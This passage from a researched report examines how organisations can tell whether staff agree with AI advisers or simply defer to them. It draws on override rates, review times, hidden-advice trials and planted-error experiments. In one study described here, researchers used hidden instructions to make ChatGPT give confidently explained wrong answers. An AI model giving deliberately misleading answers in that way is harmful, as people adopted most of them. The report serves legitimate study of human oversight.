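| The same, for society and culture, and for healthcare and wellness | About 5% each |
| The same, for software development | Under 1% |
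| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |

The researchers found no signs that distorted value judgements had actually taken hold. Severe cases are rare, but they calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a person kept her own judgement. However, the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less directive answer.

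Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This was partly because users discussed risky subjects more often, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The researchers couldn't tell whether the assistant had changed, users had become more willing to confide in it, or different people had started leaving ratings.

The severity ratings are approximate. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so rating a "severe" case "moderate" counts as close enough. The initial screening also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. More importantly, the researchers saw each conversation in isolation. If a user sent an AI-written message and regretted it a week later, her regret would appear only if she returned to the same conversation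 to say so. Most users who had acted on distorted beliefs still held them, so they had no regret to express. The figures for actual disempowerment are therefore probably too low.

A board should be especially careful about being reassured by these low rates, because the screening removed purely technical uses and the lowest rating for actions includes help with technical or low-stakes tasks. If the wholesaler's manager had pasted her parts list into Claude every Monday and charged whatever it suggested, the study would probably have screened her out.

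Even a full transcript may not show whether a user agreed with the AI or deferred to it. Many users accepted AI-written messages with a reply such as "perfect". Some may have had no view of their own, while others may have recognised exactly what they wanted to say.

### Poland's job centres and the override rate

Many organisations try to measure human control by counting overrides. The override rate is 1 − A, so it adds no information to the agreement rate and is just as ambiguous. A scoring system that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 shows how hard the override rate is to interpret. The system was a simple points formula, not a modern AI model, but staff also had to choose whether to accept or change its output.

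According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by Jędrzej Niklas, the formula used 24 pieces of information to put each unemployed person into one of three groups. The first group, 2% to 5% of people, needed little help. About two thirds went into the second group and could apply for many kinds of support. The remaining 30% or so faced serious difficulties such as disability or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little. The government intended the score to advise staff, who would make the final decision. Early statistics showed that staff changed the result in just under 1% of cases.

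That figure alone doesn't show that staff deferred. An override rate of 1% could mean that they judged every case themselves and disagreed with the computer in only 1% of them. It could also mean that they would have disagreed in 10% of cases but deferred in nine out of ten of those. A high agreement rate also takes less skill than it appears to, because someone who put everybody in the second group without looking at any files would match the computer about two thirds of the time.

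Niklas reports that the clerks mostly lacked time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Both are reasons to accept a result one disagrees with, so they are evidence of deference. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. A centre could find the profiling useless without disagreeing with its results for individual people, but these figures make it hard to believe that clerks agreed with nearly all of them.

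The national average also hides local differences. In many areas the computer in effect made the decision, while in others staff used its score as part of a broader assessment. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, analysed the same system and concluded that its real level of automation depended above all on how people used it.

The override rate could also miss decisions that people made. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, an academic study of the system, explains that counsellors had to translate people's spoken answers into preset options. AlgorithmWatch reports that they had 22 options for a person's main obstacle to finding work. The ministry advised counsellors to hide these options from the person they were interviewing. A counsellor who wanted a different result could therefore choose a different option and accept the score without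 recording an override. In some places, staff did adjust decisions to suit what the unemployed person expected.

Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against it because the government, not parliament, had decided what data the system could use. The government then abolished it. The court's ruling did not depend on whether the clerks or the computer made the decisions.

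### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Review time seems to offer more direct evidence, because nobody can judge a file they haven't had time to open. The best-known case is the American health insurer Cigna, which the investigative news organisation ProPublica examined with The Capitol Forum in 2023. Cigna's PxDx software checked whether the company accepted the claimed test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If it didn't, the software passed the claim to a company doctor to deny. Former employees said that doctors signed these denials in batches without seeing the patients' records.

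Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that speed. The doctors did not necessarily look at each claim. A former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to submit fifty.

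Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. A spokesperson called ProPublica's description a "mischaracterization", according to the trade publication Becker's (*Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*). Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers, and it is unclear how many claims the system approved. The Hospitalist reported that two members later brought a class action in California, alleging that Cigna had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

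If the documents are accurate, the doctors who signed these denials did not decide them individually. But this doesn't mean that the software was in control, because people at Cigna wrote the list and knew what adding to it would do. In 2014 they considered adding a nerve test that the company had been paying for without review. They estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added it. An investigator who looked only at the review times might have blamed an algorithm for a policy that executives chose, so she would also have to find out who could change the list.

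A longer review wouldn't prove that a doctor had exercised judgement either. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying that van Terheyden's records showed no previous deficiency. The test was meant to find out whether he had a deficiency, and it had found one. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. The second doctor's explanation doesn't establish whether that doctor reached the decision independently or looked for a reason to support the first one.

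Review times are therefore most informative when they are too short for the work. Long times are weaker evidence, because a manager can leave a price list open over lunch and record an hour's review. Targets make review times harder to interpret. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared PxDx cases. A later ProPublica report, republished by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, describes dashboards from early 2022 that allowed four minutes for requests to approve treatment in advance. Doctors complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time. If most reviews then took four minutes, an auditor could infer the target from the times but couldn't tell how long the cases needed.

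### What a low override rate can establish

A low override rate does show that people corrected few of the system's mistakes at the point of approval. Suppose an independent test finds that an adviser is wrong in 5% of cases, and staff override it in 1%. Even if every override corrected a mistake, four fifths of the mistakes got through. An auditor can work this out from the error rate and the override rate, without knowing p.

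She can't conclude from the low rate that staff deferred, or that they couldn't refuse a bad recommendation. A higher rate wouldn't necessarily be better, either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. People often reject advice they should accept. In Berger and colleagues' data, when people kept their own answer over the AI's, the AI was right more than half the time.

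A board worried by a low override rate might set a target, such as having managers override 5% of recommendations. The pricing manager could meet it by taking a penny off two thousand washers, but she would have no more influence over the prices that matter. In a job centre or a hospital, staff might meet the target by rejecting recommendations that would have helped people. A supplier could also add a few absurd recommendations for staff to reject, so that its customers met the target while still accepting everything else unread.

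Override records are more useful when someone reads them, because the reasons and names show which mistakes people can still recognise and who can recognise them. If one buyer made 90 of last year's 100 overrides and retires in June, the firm will lose most of its ability to disagree with the adviser, even though last year's override rate looks healthy.

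## Testing whether people agree or defer

To learn what people would decide without an AI adviser, an investigator has to change something and watch what they do. She can ask for their answer before they see the advice, hide the advice, alter it, switch the system off for a while, or order the organisation to pursue a different goal. All five are harder than reading files, and any of them can give misleading results.

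### An answer before the advice

The cheapest test revives what the wholesaler's analysts did in their first months. The pricing manager writes down her own price for a part, looks at the recommendation and then sets the final price. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge–adviser system, and they measure the effect of the advice by how far a person moves towards it:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

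If the manager writes £10, the adviser recommends £12 and she charges £11.50, the weight is 1.50/2.00 = 0.75. It would be 0 if she had kept her first price and 1 if she had adopted the recommendation. The formula is undefined when her first price equals the advice, and it gives erratic results when the two are close. For example, if she had written £11.90 and then charged £12.20, the weight would be 3.

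In experiments, people usually stay closer to their own answer than to the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. AI advice seems to carry similar weight. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found a weight of 0.41 for advice from a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for advice from a human expert.

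An investigator should look at how the weights are spread as well as their average, because different ways of using advice can produce the same average. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that a mean of 0.3 could come from someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30%. A manager who did that would be leaving three prices in ten to the adviser, whereas one who moved 30% of the way towards the advice on every price would still be using her own judgement on all of them.

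Writing an answer first also changes how people behave. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes how people anchor on their initial estimate and then adjust it too little. A manager who has written £10 will tend to stay close to it, but she doesn't normally write a price before seeing the recommendation, so this test probably understates how much she usually defers. The investigator can check by asking for first answers on a random half of the parts. If the manager ends up charging the recommended price for 80% of those parts and 96% of the rest, writing her own answer first has made her more independent.

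Being watched can have a similar effect. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers accepted about 14% fewer AI recommendations when a personnel evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI. An investigator can reduce this effect by telling staff that she will run tests during the year, but not when or on which cases.

### Hiding the advice at random

In the next test, the AI adviser still produces a recommendation for every case, but the software hides it in some randomly chosen cases. The investigator then counts how often people's decisions match the recommendations they couldn't see. This tells her how likely people are to reach the recommended answer by themselves, which she can't learn from approval records. Because the software picks the cases at random, the hidden and visible groups should contain about the same share of hard cases.

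Researchers have tested this in criminal courts. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed early data from what it calls the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that helps American judges decide whom to release before trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which also used a randomised trial of a pretrial score, found that showing judges the recommendation did not make their decisions about cash bail more accurate. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

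A small average effect can hide larger effects that cancel out. The 2020 analysis found suggestive evidence that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. An investigator should compare types of case before concluding that the advice makes no difference.

Hospitals offer another example of weak influence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot assessed some patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers trained a classifier to tell which doctors' notes came from consultations with an AI assessment, and it did little better than chance. The doctors may have ignored the chatbot, or its assessments may have matched what they would have found anyway. The trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have resisted a bad assessment.

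The test takes staff time on the cases where the recommendation is hidden, and if the AI adviser is better than the staff, some of those decisions will be worse. Where a mistake could injure someone, the investigator can use closed files instead. She also has to remove everything else the AI system contributed, because an AI-written summary left at the top of the file can lead people to the same answer as the hidden recommendation.

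### Planting errors

People may often follow a sound adviser, and rightly. To find out whether they would notice bad advice, the investigator has to give them some. She alters a few recommendations, keeps a sealed list of them, and holds back the resulting decisions until she has corrected them, so that no customer receives a wrong price. Two experts who haven't seen the adviser's output should agree on the right answers beforehand. The errors should range from obvious to subtle, because staff who notice a washer priced at £4,000 may still miss a valve priced 8% too high.

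Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used planted errors to study "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. In three experiments and a small additional sample, 1,372 people worked on seven puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult ChatGPT on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short, confident explanation each time.

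The first experiment had 359 participants. Those with access to ChatGPT consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They also rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, against 65 for people without access, although about half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. An investigator therefore can't judge from people's confidence whether they checked the AI's answers.

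| Experiment | Right answers without AI | With AI, when its answer was right | With AI, when its answer was wrong | Wrong answers adopted by people who consulted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| Third, with payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

The 80% figure overstates deference, because many people give the planted answer unaided. A better measure is how often the faulty advice made people miss puzzles they would otherwise have got right. In the first experiment, the advice lowered the share of right answers by 14 points across all puzzles. People consulted ChatGPT on only about half the puzzles, so the drop on those was about 27 points. If they would otherwise have got 46% of those right, like the group without AI, the advice made them miss about six in ten of the puzzles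 they would have got right, which is still a large effect.

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people worse at the puzzles but hardly changed how often they adopted wrong answers (72% with the limit, 75% without). In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of wrong AI answers, compared with 20% for the others. Shaw and Nave conclude that payment and feedback reduce surrender but don't eliminate it.

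The results without AI suggest a more cautious reading, because payment and feedback also made people much better at solving the puzzles alone. Compared with what each group achieved alone, the paid group gave 29% fewer right answers when the advice was wrong, and the other group gave 28% fewer. These percentages are rough, because each person answered only one puzzle without AI. But they show that people can catch more planted errors simply because they have become better at the task. An investigator therefore needs to know how many of her planted errors staff would have avoided without any advice.

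### Doctors who followed and doctors who refused

Students and online volunteers solving puzzles may behave differently from professionals doing their own work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* criticises the field for depending on such volunteers and on unrealistic AI systems. Most of the better evidence comes from medicine, and it is mixed.

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

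Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. After adjustment, these doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than those who were given only sound recommendations. Part of that gap may exist because good advice raised the other group's scores, so the whole gap can't be counted as deference.

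A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors recommendations from a newer ChatGPT model, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, which combined ratings from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, but they may have been deferring to the traffic light rather than judging better, and the trial did not separate the two. Either way, a small change to the screen can alter the result of a deference test, so the investigator should test staff with the screen they normally use.

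Doctors in another study resisted most bad advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse played by a researcher, and a screen of AI recommendations. They prescribed two drugs for each of six patients, first alone and then after seeing the AI's recommendation. They said they would stop 83% of unsafe recommendations from being carried out automatically, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They said they would also stop 29% of the safe ones. When the nurse argued for an unsafe dose, the doctors changed their minds 5% of the time.

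The same trial shows why an investigator shouldn't rely on weight of advice alone. That measure did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, even though the doctors were nearly three times as likely to stop the unsafe ones.

Doctors also underuse good advice. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, access to an AI model raised doctors' scores by 27.5 points, but the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than doctors using it. Medical Economics reports that people distrust and override algorithms in roughly three quarters of studies on the subject, and that the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

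The studies disagree partly because their designs differed. Festor and colleagues planted extreme doses, told the doctors that nobody had yet evaluated the system on new patients, and had them commit to their own dose first. The radiologists had no such warning and had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Professionals probably reject advice that is grossly wrong in their own field but accept many plausible mistakes from a system they have come to trust. These experiments lasted minutes or hours, so they provide little evidence about the wholesaler's manager after two years.

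They also planted errors in a quarter to a half of the recommendations. Staff at work would soon notice that rate. One error per hundred would be more realistic, but the investigator would then need 4,000 recommendations to plant forty errors. A planted error that goes uncorrected can do harm, and staff who discover the exercise by accident may stop trusting whoever ordered it.

### A month without the system

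Hiding single recommendations leaves the AI adviser's other work in place. At the wholesaler, the stock system would still flag late deliveries, and the adviser would still narrow sixty pipe makers to a shortlist of three. Switching everything off for a month tests all these stages together. The investigator keeps a hidden copy running to compare what it would have flagged, shortlisted and recommended with what people did. A firm with twelve branches could switch the system off in six chosen at random, then swap the two groups, so that an unusually busy month isn't mistaken for an effect of the test.

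This is usually the most disruptive test, because work slows down and customers may suffer. It is also easy to evade. Staff can keep using last month's price list, postpone hard cases until the system returns, or ask a chatbot on their own phones. The investigator should choose a period that includes some decisions that can't wait, and count the decisions that staff postpone.

If people struggle without the system, the organisation depends on it, but they may not have been deferring to it. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS. She can still go where she wants. So the investigator should look at what people chose as well as how long they took. If the buyers take three weeks longer but pick the same pipe makers, the firm depends on the AI adviser for speed. If they pick different ones, and still prefer their own choice after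 seeing the adviser's, the adviser had probably been making the decision.

### An order to change direction

An organisation may pass all these tests and still be unable to pursue a goal that its AI adviser isn't working towards. The board can test this by ordering a change the adviser would not have recommended. For example, the wholesaler's directors might cap price rises on every heating part at 2% between November and March, even if this lowers profits. The investigator then records how long the change takes, who has to act, and whether the directors can confirm it from invoices without using the system's reports.

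The order is a useful test only if it requires something the adviser wouldn't have done anyway. The investigator should therefore first check whether the adviser had already planned to recommend holding heating prices steady. She should also check whether the order achieved its purpose. The adviser might keep every heating part within the 2% limit but raise the price of the fittings that builders buy with them, so that a new boiler costs a customer just as much as before.

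A failure is harder to interpret, because organisations also carried out orders late and badly before they had AI. The investigator can compare the result with how a similar change went before the organisation adopted the adviser, or in a department that doesn't use it. The main cost of the test is the profit lost over the winter, so the board should order only a change it is willing to accept.

### An audit of the credit desk

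Suppose the wholesaler's credit desk decides which builders may buy on credit. An AI adviser recommends approving or refusing each application, and five clerks make the decisions. Over three months, an auditor has the software hide the recommendation on a random 200 of 400 applications. On another 40, she reverses recommendations that two retired credit managers have independently judged correct. She corrects these decisions before any builder hears the result.

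| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions matching a visible recommendation | 192 of 200 | 96% |
| Decisions matching a hidden recommendation | 156 of 200 | 78% |
| Planted errors caught | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |

The clerks departed from the adviser 44 times when they couldn't see its recommendation and only 8 times when they could. Seeing the recommendation therefore removed 36 of every 44 disagreements. In the agreement formula this gives

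ε = (0.96 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78) = 0.82

Measured against all 200 applications, the recommendation changed about 18% of decisions.

The estimate of 0.82 is imprecise because it depends on just eight disagreements. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 0.91. Four times as many applications would narrow the interval to between 0.74 and 0.87, if the proportions stayed the same. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater, because the calculation treats every application as independent even though the same five clerks decided them all.

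Taken alone, an ε of 0.82 could be harmless. The clerks might defer on close calls, where the adviser's answer is probably better, and refuse when it is plainly wrong. That would be a good explanation if they had caught 36 of the 40 planted errors. They would then be like the patient who follows a good doctor but would object to a tenfold dose.

The clerks caught the bad advice on only nine of the 40 applications. Clerks who could judge all 40 correctly by themselves, but deferred 82% of the time however good or bad the advice was, would have caught it on about seven. Nine is close to seven, so the auditor has no sign that the clerks defer less when the advice is bad.

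But the planted errors may have been too hard for the clerks. To find out, the auditor gives the same 40 applications, without any recommendation, to comparable clerks at another branch. If they decide 36 correctly, the clerks on the credit desk probably have the skill but don't use it when they see a recommendation. If they decide only 12 correctly, the nine errors the credit desk caught are three quarters of what could be expected. In that case the credit desk clerks mainly lack skill, and telling them to be more sceptical would achieve little.

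The auditor should also look at each clerk separately, because the average may not describe any of them. She would find an ε of about 0.8 if four clerks always followed the adviser and the fifth never did. The fifth clerk might also have found most of the nine errors caught.

Even if the clerks defer, the firm may still be able to correct the adviser. If the adviser wrongly approves a builder who can't pay, the unpaid bill appears in the firm's accounts and the finance director can investigate, but if it wrongly refuses a good customer, the builder goes elsewhere and the accounts don't show the mistake. If the comparison branch confirms that the errors were easy enough to spot, the auditor could report that the adviser influences which builders get credit and probably controls which ones don't. Her finding would not extend to the rest of the wholesaler.

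### What the tests cannot reach

The audit covers only builders who applied. If the AI adviser also decides which customers to invite to open an account, hiding its recommendations on applications won't help the auditor learn about the builders it never invited. She could compare the invitations with a list someone draws up from the sales records, but neither list would include a kind of customer that nobody at the firm has thought of.

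The tests also count a view as a person's own even if the adviser has already changed it, as with the pricing manager's new idea of a fair mark-up. If the adviser has persuaded clerks that small firms are bad risks, they will refuse those firms whether or not they can see its recommendation.

Newer staff present a more basic difficulty, because a clerk who learned the job by reading the adviser's recommendations has no earlier judgement to recover. She might match the adviser on 190 of 200 cases when its recommendations are hidden and 192 of 200 when they are visible. Her ε would then be only 0.20, although everything she knows about credit came from the adviser. The auditor can show the same files to people who have never used it, such as credit managers at another firm. Because they will bring different aims and experience, their disagreements with her show that another answer was possible,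 but not that she would have reached it without the adviser.

### A board with ten decisions a year

Hiding an AI adviser's recommendations at random doesn't work for a board that makes ten large decisions a year, because ten is too few to rule out chance. Suppose the board sees the recommendation on five decisions and follows all five, then makes the recommended choice on three of the five where it was hidden. Even if seeing the recommendations had no effect, both disagreements would fall among the hidden five 22% of the time. Few boards would also agree to decide on a merger with half the evidence missing, and planting an error in a real merger paper would be reckless.

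Before the AI-written paper goes out, the board can ask each director to read the underlying figures and write half a page giving a provisional choice, the main reason for it and what would change her mind. The company secretary keeps these notes sealed until after the vote. If six of nine directors oppose an acquisition beforehand and all nine support it afterwards, the investigator can ask the six what changed their minds and check whether it was true. It is also informative if most directors write that they have no view.

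For one or two decisions a year, the board could give the raw evidence to two capable people who have no access to the AI adviser, and ask them to list the options before recommending one. Comparing their options with those in the board paper is the nearest substitute for testing the agenda. They may disagree with the adviser for many reasons, including their own mistakes, so the investigator should study the reasons rather than count the disagreements.

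A rehearsal can safely include planted errors. For example, the directors could spend an afternoon on an invented acquisition whose AI-written paper omits a large pension debt shown in the attached accounts. They will probably be more alert than usual, as the doctors in Festor and colleagues' simulated ward may have been. Missing the debt would therefore be fairly strong evidence about how they read real papers, while finding it would be weaker evidence.

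Staff below the board make hundreds of smaller judgements that shape its ten decisions, such as which risks to mention and which forecasts to use. An investigator can test these judgements with the same methods she used on the credit desk. For the board itself, she should report particular decisions, not an overall percentage. She might write that on four of last year's ten decisions, most directors had no view before they read the AI adviser's paper, and that on one of those four, the independent pair found a serious option that the paper omitted.

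## Keeping the ability to overrule

A board that wants its people to stay able to refuse bad advice can start with measures that need only a resolution, then add those that need staff time, money or outside help. Each measure counters a particular pressure, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Decisions that people keep

The first step is to reserve some decisions for people. The wholesaler's board might have people choose suppliers and decide whether to withdraw a customer's credit, while the AI adviser prices washers. This makes the volume manageable, because a manager who can't judge 40,000 prices could still judge forty. The board should reserve the decisions where mistakes are hardest to undo.

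People need to frame the decisions reserved for them as well as approve them, because advice changes what they pay attention to. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to unknowingly give risk more weight in simulated court decisions. A buyer choosing a pipe maker, for example, should therefore draw up her own shortlist before she opens the adviser's. This takes about three weeks of her time and may produce a worse shortlist.

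### A judgement before the advice

When people share a decision with the adviser, the firm can routinely require them to record their own view before they see its advice, not only as a test. This counters the habit of adopting whatever is on the screen. Psychologists call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three alternatives to showing people an AI's suggestion immediately. In the experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of cases it had picked the wrong ingredient to remove. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

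| Correct choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people chose the ingredient it had picked 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing design. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy they had lost by following bad suggestions. It did not improve their results overall, which suggests that they also followed good suggestions slightly less often. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

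Later results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plan for a piece of writing. Asking them to identify the plan's unstated assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to their mental effort. Participants found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed. Asking both questions may have been no better than asking one, or worse. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions doctors who grow tired of alerts. A board should therefore use forcing for a few important decisions and test whether it works there.

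Explanations, which many suppliers offer instead, are a poor substitute. In five studies with 731 participants, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased overreliance, perhaps by increasing trust. A page of reasons for choosing a pipe maker helps the buyer only if she can check them quickly, for example by opening the delivery records.

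The form on which people record their first view should let them write "no view". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice had this effect even when it was wrong and people had a financial incentive to be accurate. The AI in that experiment was nearly always wrong, so the effect of a mostly reliable adviser remains untested.

### A limit on the adviser's weight

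A good record makes checking look wasteful, so people may go on trusting an adviser after it gets worse. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes adjusting the adviser's weight as the evidence changes. The firm combines the adviser's recommendation with one from a reference method that it has validated independently:

action taken = α × adviser's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

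Here α is the adviser's weight, from 0 to 1. With a reference price of £10 and an α of 0.25, the firm charges £10.50 for a valve that the adviser prices at £12.

Other things being equal, the firm gives the adviser less weight when Belief-at-Risk rises. This measure is H(1 + D)C, where H is how uncertain the firm is about current conditions, D is how sharply its beliefs have just changed, and C is the loss it expects. Suppose the firm has thought for some time that there is a 10% chance of a slump that would cost it £100,000. H is then 0.47, D is 0 and C is £10,000, so the measure is about 4,700. If bad news raises the chance to 50%, H becomes 1, D about 0.51 and C £50,000. The measure rises to about 75,500, which is a strong reason to rely less on the adviser. The adviser doesn't gain weight by saying it is confident.

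Dixon tested the policy on simulated investment portfolios, with 500 runs for each quality of AI. The average annual growth rates were:

| Quality of the AI | Reference alone | AI alone | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then failing | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy lowers growth by 2.8 percentage points a year if the AI is perfect and prevents a loss of 8.1 points if the AI fails. These results come from a market that Dixon designed. To copy the policy, an organisation needs a sound reference method, which the wholesaler lost when the analysts stopped setting prices. A board deciding on a merger cannot blend a yes with a no, so it would have to limit the adviser's influence in some other way.

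A cruder limit is to ignore the adviser in a fixed share of cases. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates shoppers whose AI agents have a bias that sellers and the shopping platform learn to exploit. When shoppers ignored the agent and picked the best product themselves in 10% to 20% of purchases, the harm fell by 9% to 20%. Even when they did so half the time, 41% of the harm remained, and correcting the agents' bias would reduce the harm more.

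### People who can work without it

Skills fade through disuse, and firms may also stop teaching them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that employers will stop investing in human abilities they expect AI to replace, even before AI can replace them.

The wholesaler could have two people spend a day a week pricing 200 randomly chosen parts without the adviser. At £200 per person per day, 48 weeks of this would cost £19,200. It would keep them in practice, give the firm a current estimate of how often the adviser is wrong, and supply reference prices for a policy like Dixon's. Nobody knows how much practice is enough, since the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether skill fades at all. Two people couldn't price 40,000 parts if the system failed, but they could cover the best sellers and train others.

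### A way out and a second source

The best time to make leaving a supplier easier is before the purchase, when the supplier still wants the sale. The contract should let the firm export its data in a usable format, change the adviser's instructions and refuse a new version of the model until the firm has tested it. The board should also keep its own written statement of its goals, so that it can tell when the adviser is pursuing something else. Once a year, one branch could work for a week with another supplier's system or by hand.

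The case for these precautions rests on economic reasoning rather than experiments, but a board can estimate what they cost. If a supplier offers 15% off a £200,000 annual fee in return for a five-year exclusive contract, keeping the freedom to leave costs £30,000 a year.

The adviser often supplies both the recommendation and the report on how it turned out. Independent sources help counter this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists second opinions among the measures that have had positive effects. The second adviser should work from the original evidence without seeing the first one's answer. For routine decisions, a warehouse delivery log or a count of lost customers may be enough. An outside expert costs more, so the firm might consult one only on its largest decisions.

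### Letting affected people object

Some mistakes are visible only to the people they harm, such as a builder the credit desk wrongly turns down. A right to contest the decision gives him a way to tell the firm.

Green explains why this right often achieves little. People can use it only after the decision has harmed them, many don't know about it or can't afford to use it, and the remedy may come late. An organisation that hears few complaints can't assume that it makes few mistakes.

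The credit desk could instead phone twenty refused builders a month and ask what it had missed. It could also give another twenty, picked at random, a £500 credit limit and see who pays. It would lose at most £10,000 a month and would learn whether the adviser's refusals were right.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green's main argument is that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require human discretion, and some require oversight to be "meaningful". He argues that people can't reliably do what any of these rules require. In London, for instance, police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do depart from risk scores, but often to detain people who would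 have been released based on the score alone.

Green concludes that rules requiring human oversight make matters worse by legitimising faulty systems. An agency can buy a system it doesn't trust because a person will check the output, then blame that person when something goes wrong. In State v. Loomis (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing if they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use scores if they may inform only sentences that judges would have reached anyway, since scores can't improve sentences without changing some of them.

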